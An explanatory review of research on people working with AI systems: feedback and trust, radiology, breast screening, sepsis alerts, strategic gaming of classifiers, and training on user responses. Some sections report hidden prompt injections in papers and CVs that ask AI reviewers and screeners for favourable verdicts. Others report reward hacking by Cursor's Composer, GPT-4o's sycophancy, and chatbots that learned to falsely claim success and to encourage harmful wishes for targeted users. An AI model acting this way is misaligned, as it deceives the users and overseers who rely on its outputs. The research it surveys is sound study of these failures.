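The main objection to the 2024 review is that the experiments it covered gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers. In a typical study, participants had a single session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any such feedback.

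Studies with feedback tended to show better results, as the average differences from the better of the two show.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Taken together, the studies give only weak evidence that feedback matters. The data are about 2.4 times as likely if it matters as if it doesn't. Among studies with explanations, they are 21 times as likely, which is strong evidence. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the explained answer was right.

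However, the +0.30 estimate comes from 24 results, and its range of plausible values includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may differ in other ways, such as using tasks with clearer answers. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the 2024 review's other factors to their analysis. The direction of the effect stayed the same each time, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

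In case-by-case data from three studies, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This can bring the pair up to the AI's level, but to go beyond it, people have to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Even if Berger and colleagues are right, many employers would struggle to act on the finding. Judges see the results of only some of their decisions, and a radiologist may wait two years to hear about a missed cancer. Feedback can also do harm when errors are rare. In the visual search experiments, it made people even less willing to report a target.

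### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts use a model's output by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (such as the treating doctor's notes and lab results) and some with both. The AI was a research model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it used no clinical history.

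Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced specialists to judge every case and treated their average opinion as the right answer. By that standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that was missing from the AI's predictions.

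Showing them the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to those predictions, but on average they agreed with the specialists no more than before, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history brought them 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

Radiologists' average accuracy did not change because gains on some cases offset losses on others. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, but radiologists did worse with uncertain predictions than with none. The losses suggest that radiologists weighed the predictions incorrectly, since more evidence would not, on average, make someone who weighed it correctly less accurate.

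Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. The researchers describe the behaviour in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), and their best-fitting model is roughly

new odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88.

Here the strength of the AI's evidence is how many times higher its odds are than the odds for a typical patient.

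Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 30% chance of it, and the AI reports 40%. The AI's odds (0.67) are six times the typical patient's (0.11). But if the AI is responding to the same faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing, so the estimate should stay at 30%. The formula instead gives new odds of 6^0.26 × 0.43^0.88, or about 0.76, so the AI's uncertain prediction raises the radiologist's estimate to 43% for no good reason. Giving full weight to both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own estimate would raise it to 72%. When the AI does detect something new, however, the low weight on its prediction means the radiologist makes too little use of that information.

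Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is a version of the deferral rule in which the person who takes the case doesn't see the AI's answer.

The result is limited by the age of the model, which dates from 2019. Agreement with five specialists also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since they may share mistakes, but the findings held when the researchers defined the right answer in several other ways.

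### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI mainly to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every image. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to standard reading or to reading with AI, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

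*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures below come from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and a summary by epocrates.

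| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work (two radiologists = 100) | 100 | 56 |

If reading work means the number of readings, the saving implies that about 12% of mammograms went to two radiologists and 88% to one.

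The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could have been chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse than standard reading, which is easier than showing it was better. AusDoc reports that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large ones.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found so soon. The sensitivities imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group and 1.55 in the AI group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 in the following two years. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening. Some might never have caused trouble, although the position paper notes that most were small and invasive and cites this as a sign of real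 benefit. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the extra cancers needed early detection.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without lowering the standard of screening. It doesn't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists also used the software as decision support while reading, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the scores.

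A retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, gives an idea of what would happen without a person. The software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the other images, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone undetected. But the software also gave a score of 10 to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had not found. The software and the radiologists seem to miss different cancers, which is the condition for synergy.

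### Sepsis alerts and quick answers

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs fast treatment. The TREWS system monitors hospital patients' records and alerts staff when it detects signs of sepsis. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

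Clinicians were not assigned at random to respond quickly or slowly, so the finding does not prove that a prompt human response to AI saves lives. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may wait more than three hours because the care team is small or overwhelmed, conditions that could harm patients with or without an alert.

Differences in ward workload could produce the whole effect, even if confirming an alert makes no difference. Suppose that 1,000 patients are on quiet wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time, and 1,000 are on overloaded wards, where 20% die and staff confirm 40% in time.

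| | Alerts confirmed in time | Alerts confirmed late |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on quiet wards | 800 (96 die) | 200 (24 die) |
| Patients on overloaded wards | 400 (80 die) | 600 (120 die) |
| Mortality | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The difference in this example is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, even though the alerts saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many factors, so the confounding in their study is probably smaller, but nobody can know how much remains.

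Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is more limited and mostly concerns the speed of treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, of which only three examined what happened after hospitals started using the alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had AI alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics plausibly save lives, so this trial is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that alerts help.

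Alert systems also vary in quality. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a widely used commercial model caught only a third of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Quickly confirming alerts like those would mostly waste clinicians' time.

None of these studies could test the AI alone, because an alert doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. For such systems, the only sensible comparison is between people working with the AI and people working without it.

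### When removing the person would raise accuracy

Removing the person raises average accuracy when the AI is better at the task and the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Both conditions held for the fake reviews and, it seems, for the diagnoses in the GPT-4 trial. Most of the bail judges and hiring managers who overrode an algorithm were in a similar position. The AI was not better than people at the bird picture task, and the breast screening results suggest that radiologists and software catch different cancers.

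A company can check this by measuring how people alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same cases. If the AI alone does best overall but the company can identify a group of cases on which people do better, letting people handle those cases would be more accurate than removing them from every case.

However, average accuracy counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth keeping in fields such as radiology and bail if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. As an invented example, suppose an AI alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 5 of them severe, while a person with the AI makes 70, only 1 of them severe. The AI is more accurate by 2 percentage points. But if a severe error is k times as bad as an ordinary one, the AI's errors are equivalent to 45 + 5k ordinary errors and the pair's to 69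 + k, so the pair does less harm when k is greater than 6.

An average can also hide which people the errors affect. A single accuracy figure would not have shown the narrower gaps between groups of children in the Colorado trial. It also leaves out the value of people's time, which was much of the benefit in MASAI, and a patient's wish to have a doctor be accountable for a refusal. Where the law requires a person, as Arizona's does for many medical denials, an insurer cannot legally use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether its doctors decide better with the model than without it.

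These experiments are mostly short, and the update's researchers warn that they don't show how working with AI affects people's skills. This gap matters most where experts provide the standard for judging the AI. Agarwal and colleagues needed five specialists with long experience to read the same X-rays before they could say that their model beat most radiologists. If hospitals stopped training people to read X-rays, nobody could make that comparison for later models.

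## How do people game AI systems to get the output they want?

A loan applicant who finds out or guesses what raises the software's score may change the application to match, whereas a chest X-ray looks the same whether or not the patient knows how the software scores it. A system that does well on a fixed set of test cases can therefore do worse once the people it judges start to respond to it.

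Some of the ways people respond to an AI system make its decisions better. Suppose a lender's software scores people partly on their bank balance. If the software misread the balance, the applicant can correct it by sending in a statement. An applicant who saves for six months becomes a safer borrower. Someone who borrows €2,000 from a cousin for the week of the application is gaming the system, because the score rises while the risk of default stays the same.

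It can be hard to distinguish gaming a system from responding to it in a desirable way. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early paper on a Kenyan experiment, that an exam changes students' behaviour in a desirable way if it makes them study. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the top five reasons for saving in a digital account was to qualify for a bigger loan. Those savers are responding to the lender's rule, but they do have the money.

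### A loan that needs a score of 60

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a two-player game. The first player publishes a rule for accepting people. The second knows the rule and can change their own data, which is worthwhile only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. In the paper's example, a school considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because the number is closely related to success at school. Parents who know this can buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

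Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for tactics that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. The same weighing of benefits against drawbacks applies to fraud, such as a fabricated photograph in an insurance claim, but the drawbacks then include the risk of punishment.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60, and lending does make sense from a true score of 60 up. The loan is worth 20 to the applicant, and each extra point costs 2 to fake. Someone with a true score of 50 can fake the missing 10 points for 20 and break even. If people who break even go ahead, everyone from 50 up gets approved. With 10 applicants at each true score from 40 to 89, the lender approves 400 people when it should approve 300.

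The lender can anticipate this and raise the bar to 70. Only people who truly score 60 or more can afford to reach it, so the lender approves exactly the 300 qualified applicants. But the 100 applicants who truly score 60 to 69 must fake points to get the loans they deserve. Together they spend 1,100 on faking, the same amount the unqualified applicants spent when the bar was 60. An applicant with a true score of 65 who refuses to fake is rejected.

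The higher bar works this well only because faking costs everyone the same. Suppose instead that at each score, half the applicants can fake a point at a cost of 1 and the other half at a cost of 4. The first group can add up to 20 points and the second only 5. With the bar at 70, the lender approves 50 unqualified applicants and refuses 25 qualified ones. Any bar from 65 to 80 gives the same total of 75 mistakes, and any other bar gives more. Within that range, for each unqualified applicant in the first group that a higher bar keeps out, it also refuses a qualified applicant in the second.

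Ignoring gaming can make a model much less accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports a simulation in which a standard model was right 81% of the time when people left their data alone and about 54% of the time when they changed it in response to the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained to allow for these changes was right about 80% of the time, though it was given information about how hard faking was for the simulated people.

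In general, finding even a nearly optimal rule can take an impractical amount of computing. Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable in some cases, such as when the cost of reaching a given state doesn't depend on how the person got there. For example, 100 books cost the same whether someone buys them all at once or a few at a time.

### The experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya use people's phone records to decide how much to lend them, and about 27% of adults there had such a loan outstanding when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They had 1,557 people in Nairobi install an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted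 about them, such as their income or intelligence.

The researchers first paid people for single behaviours, at randomly chosen rates, to learn how easily they could change each one. One offer was 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent offered per text, but called only about 0.5 more people on average for each extra cent offered per person called during working hours. The estimate for texts is imprecise, but the researchers could firmly reject the idea that payments had no effect.

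The researchers' model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change:

cost = ½ × c × (change)².

A person sends extra texts until the effort of sending another equals the payment for it. The number of extra texts is then the payment divided by c, which measures how quickly the effort grows. The estimates of c were 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of one cent each would therefore produce about 33 extra texts, two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call. Calls are harder to fake because they take more effort, and incoming calls also need another person's help.

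People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, as in the second version of the loan example. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9% easier. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then used these costs to build rules that accounted for gaming. High earners in the sample tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so the standard rule for predicting income rewarded calls and deducted money for texts. Because anyone can easily stop texting for a week, the adjusted rule cut the deduction per text by about three-quarters but the reward per call by only 13%.

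In the last stage, the app told some participants only what it was trying to guess, for instance that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as high earners. Others also saw the rule in plain language, as a fixed sum with a set number of shillings added or subtracted for every ten calls or texts, and had sliders to work out what they would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule, compared with 39% when they had to guess it.

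The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid them based on their true characteristics.

| | People told only the target | People told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. With both rules disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower, a difference that was statistically significant across all the predictions together but not for income alone. The adjusted rule was slightly less accurate on behaviour recorded before anyone had a reason to fake it.

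The result is encouraging, but the setting was easier than lending. The payments were a few dollars a week, and people with a large loan at stake would probably try harder to game the system. Phone use was also a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation.

### Listeners, drivers and freelancers

Users of recommendation systems also change their behaviour to get better recommendations, but they usually want the system to learn what they like. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The songs were random in every case.

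People who thought likes counted used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted. The researchers had also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds, which suggests they were giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

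Participants may simply have done what the instructions hinted at. Cen and colleagues reply that people promised recommendations also clicked more on controls the instructions hadn't mentioned. However, the description of the algorithm affected people who expected no recommendations about as much as those who did, which surprised the researchers. If planning ahead explained everything, the description should have had a larger effect on people who expected to benefit from recommendations. Habits carried over from Spotify could explain some of this.

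In a follow-up survey, nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so the platform would not flood them with more of it. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. A person who skips a favourite song for this reason sends a false signal, which may later become training data, to get recommendations that suit them. This is partly gaming and partly a correction, because they have no better way to tell the platform that they like the song but only want to hear it occasionally.

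Platform workers' interests conflict more with the platform's. Cen and colleagues cite research on strategic behaviour by freelancers and ride-share drivers. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers, although they were still waiting at the airport, and raised fares. The drivers then came back online to collect the higher fares.

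Freelancers find it harder to game a platform's score when they don't know what it measures. Hatim Rahman's 2021 study describes how workers reacted when a large freelancing site introduced a score with hidden criteria. Some tried different kinds of contract to see what changed their score, while others protected theirs by using the site less.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers and screeners

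Language models let people game a system without knowing its scoring rule. Someone who expects an AI to judge a document can hide instructions to it in the text, where a human reader is unlikely to notice them. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions asking for a favourable review in research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. Nikkei counted 17 such papers, according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Smithsonian magazine reports that the journal Nature then found 18 in its own search, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

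Both counts are tiny compared with the number of papers that researchers post, though they include only the cases that reporters found. Job applicants seem to do it much more often. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) describes an analysis by Duke University and its partners of 200,000 CVs from a popular hiring platform, at least 1% of which contained hidden instructions. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, according to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because hidden text isn't always an instruction and the two pools of applicants differ.

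There is less evidence on whether it gets anyone a job. Built In mentions a Reddit user who reported going three months without a reply, then getting three interviews after trying it. But people it didn't work for have little reason to post about it, and a CV that gets past the software still has to impress a recruiter.

### Secrecy, better inputs, penalties and spot checks

The simplest defence is to keep the rule secret. In Kenya this worked in the short run, since people who had to guess the rule often changed the wrong behaviour. Over time, people can work out a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from learning how to improve or whether the lender has made a mistake, and EU data protection law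 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy does not protect against hidden instructions, which work even if the person using them doesn't know the rule.

Companies often combine secrecy with regular retraining, so that the model learns from data people have already gamed. But people can then game each new rule. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, the retrained model performed almost as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Its predictions of intelligence ended up less accurate than if the researchers had never retrained it.

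Using inputs that are harder to fake is a more lasting remedy, but dropping the easily faked ones wastes information. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easier ones to manipulate. The adjusted rule kept such inputs when they were useful but gave them less weight. Unchecked answers are probably the easiest to fake. In one study the researchers cite, a census that asked about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

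Penalties raise the cost of faking. In the loan example, suppose the lender checks one application in ten, recognises every fake it checks, and responds to each by cancelling the loan and imposing a penalty. An applicant who needs one extra point expects to gain 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 from faking it, before the penalty. To deter this applicant, the penalty has to exceed 160, eight times the value of the loan. If the lender checks half of all applications, a penalty just above 16 is enough. Rare checks are cheaper, but they require penalties that would be very harsh on anyone wrongly accused.

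In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) imposed heavy penalties on reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, rather than on authors who had hidden instructions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers broke this promise in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

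A person verified every flagged review before the conference acted, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They say the check may have caught only the most careless violations, so the true number was probably higher. Some reviewers broke the no-AI rule even though they had chosen it or said they could accept it, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to check. It is too early to tell whether the penalties will deter anyone.

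The penalty for hiding AI prompts in a CV depends on who reads it. HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems* quotes one recruiter who sees an application with hidden text almost every week and rejects every one. Another, who phoned an applicant and found them apologetic, said that some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius. Such an unpredictable penalty is unlikely to discourage someone who has already sent a hundred applications.

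Random human checks can miss hidden instructions. If 1% of CVs contain them, a random sample of 100 will include none about 37% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, the page looks normal to a recruiter who doesn't know how to look for them. Scanning every document with software and having a person examine what it flags is more efficient. Random checks are better at revealing other kinds of gaming. A recruiter can rate a sample of CVs without seeing the AI's scores, and then look into the ones the AI rated much higher.

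### When gaming is self-defence

Some people who game AI systems argue that they were treated badly first. One author told Nikkei that hidden instructions in papers were a defence against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI at all. According to The Decoder (2025), Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice in similar terms, while a professor at the South Korean university KAIST called it unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn. Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed some use. Job applicants have a similar complaint. A career adviser told The Independent that candidates who have sent over 100 applications "will try anything to just get an interview", and experts cited by the newspaper also attribute the gaming to resentment of recruiters' growing use of AI.

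The argument is sometimes right. In the loan example, an applicant with a true score of 65 facing a bar of 70 can get the correct decision only by faking. The lender set the bar there because it assumed people would fake, so it can hardly blame this applicant for doing so. The listener who skips a favourite song also does no obvious harm to anyone.

The argument that hidden instructions deter reviewers from using AI is much weaker when the instructions ask for praise. An author who only wanted to stop a reviewer from handing the work to an AI could use instructions that expose the reviewer or spoil the review. Asking for a good review helps a bad paper as much as a good one. Because conferences have limited space and employers can hold only so many interviews, authors and job applicants who are honest, or who don't know the trick, lose places to those who use it.

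Self-defence is also a poor excuse when people have a legitimate way to protect themselves. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors can require that nobody use AI to review their paper if they accept the same restriction when reviewing others' work. The 795 violations show that this protection was imperfect, but the conference was enforcing it. An employer could offer applicants something similar by promising that a person will read every CV the software rejects. Applicants would then have much less excuse for hiding instructions in their CVs, but the employer would lose much of the benefit of using the software if hundreds of people applied.

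## What happens when people's responses train the model?

An applicant who fools a screening system gets a better decision, and if the employer trains the next version on that decision, the trick also affects how the system judges other applicants. Honest responses can mislead a model too. Companies train on clicks, ratings, edits and operators' corrections because these are cheap and plentiful, but these data record what people did with an output, and people often accept wrong outputs.

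### From a keypress to a new model

Cursor, the code editor that most of the developers in METR's first trial used, has described the whole path for its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing. Cursor converts each response into a *reward*, a number that training tries to increase. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

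0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does better by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. Training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. Cursor then releases the updated model and collects responses to that version, because the method needs fresh data from the model it is adjusting. In September 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The model trained on users' responses made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

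The company decides how users' responses are rewarded in training. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would have moved the threshold to 40%. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to measure how much of the accepted text programmers kept as well. An early version of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, had the opposite problem and produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

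### The cases nobody corrects

An insurer's operators see only the claims that the software passes to them. Suppose the software misreads invoices from a new chain of clinics, taking the invoice date for the treatment date with 97% confidence. Because it is so confident, it never passes these claims to the operators, and retraining on their corrections doesn't fix the mistake. Customer complaints may reveal wrong refusals but will reveal few wrong payments.

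Researchers call this kind of gap the *selective labels* problem. It also affects bail decisions, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending and content moderation. The usual statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is seldom true, because the cases people find easiest to decide one way may never appear.

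The remedy is to give every case a known chance of review. Suppose the software decides 5,000 claims alone and gets 100 wrong. An operator who reviews a random 250 of them, without seeing the software's answers, will find about 5 errors. Each reviewed claim represents 20 claims, so the estimated total is 100 errors. When the insurer retrains the model, it should also give each of these reviewed claims 20 times the weight of a claim the software deferred to an operator, because every deferred claim was certain to be reviewed.

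Five errors in a random sample of 250 are enough to show that something is wrong, but the true error rate could still be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.6%. Random samples are an inefficient way to find errors when errors are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows this with an AI that missed 55% of the postings it should have flagged. Only 13% of all postings should have been flagged, so a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 misses.

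The insurer can find more errors for the same effort by reviewing suspicious groups at a higher rate, as long as it knows each claim's chance of selection. If 1,000 of the claims come from new clinics and contain 60 of the 100 errors, reviewing 200 of those claims and 50 of the other 4,000 would find about 12 errors. The insurer should still review some of the other 4,000, because the next systematic mistake may be in a group that nobody suspects.

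Random review is less useful when the decision prevents the evidence from being collected. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of doctors who are confident that some patients don't need a test and so never order it. A second doctor can say whether the test seemed necessary, but only running it would give the result.

A model can also exploit gaps in its training data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid tool call, which is a malformed request to do something such as read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

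### When agreement turns errors into right answers

Operators who do review a case can still put the model's mistakes into the training data. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 claims right, and operators see every claim with the model's answer attached. If they correct 20 of the 100 errors and accept everything else, the records will contain 80 wrong answers that look confirmed.

The old model agrees with these records on 980 claims, so it appears 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate. A perfect new model would agree with them on only 920, so an insurer that used the records to compare the two would keep the worse model.

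The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If operators can accept a label with one click but must type a reason to override it, the resulting data will probably make the model look more accurate than it is.

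In medicine, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If doctors trust a wrong prediction of death, they may give a patient pain relief instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the data used to train the next version of the model.

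Adam and colleagues simulated a model learning from doctors' responses to its predictions, using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor followed the prediction, the researchers changed the patient's record from survived to died. They then retrained the model and tested it on unaltered records. Initially, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who survived. When doctors always followed the model, that share kept growing as the updates continued.

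In one of the simulations, the model came to wrongly predict death for more survivors. But its AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed steady because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order of risk.

In the simulation, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did worse than one that learned from clean records every year, but better than one that learned from records its own predictions had altered. The model deteriorated much more slowly when doctors followed it only some of the time. Discarding the records of every new patient the model had predicted would die also worked well, almost as well as removing exactly the altered records. A real hospital could not identify the altered records, and a random check for accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the patients in those records really did die.

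Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The simulation assumes that a patient always dies if doctors wrongly give up on treatment, but real doctors would often see that a patient was recovering.

### The GPT-4o update

End users' ratings can distort training in another way, because people may like an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and started withdrawing the update the next day.

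During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company gave this account of its own mistake about a week after the release, and did not include a measurement of how much the ratings contributed to the change in the model's behavior.

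The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If ratings favour agreeable answers, a model trained on ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add such tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

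The people who rate responses may also be an unusual minority of users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "love" reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot as a reward, and only about 0.1% of messages received one. The method combined this reward with separate ones for safety and for helpfulness as judged by expert annotators.

### Learning whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the trained chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful wish, such as returning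 to drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it because these users rated encouragement highly.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in almost all the settings. It appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what the conversation revealed about them, and behaved properly with the rest. Training produced this split because telling the two groups apart earns the highest score. Encouraging everyone would lose good ratings from the 98%, and refusing everyone would lose them from the 2%.

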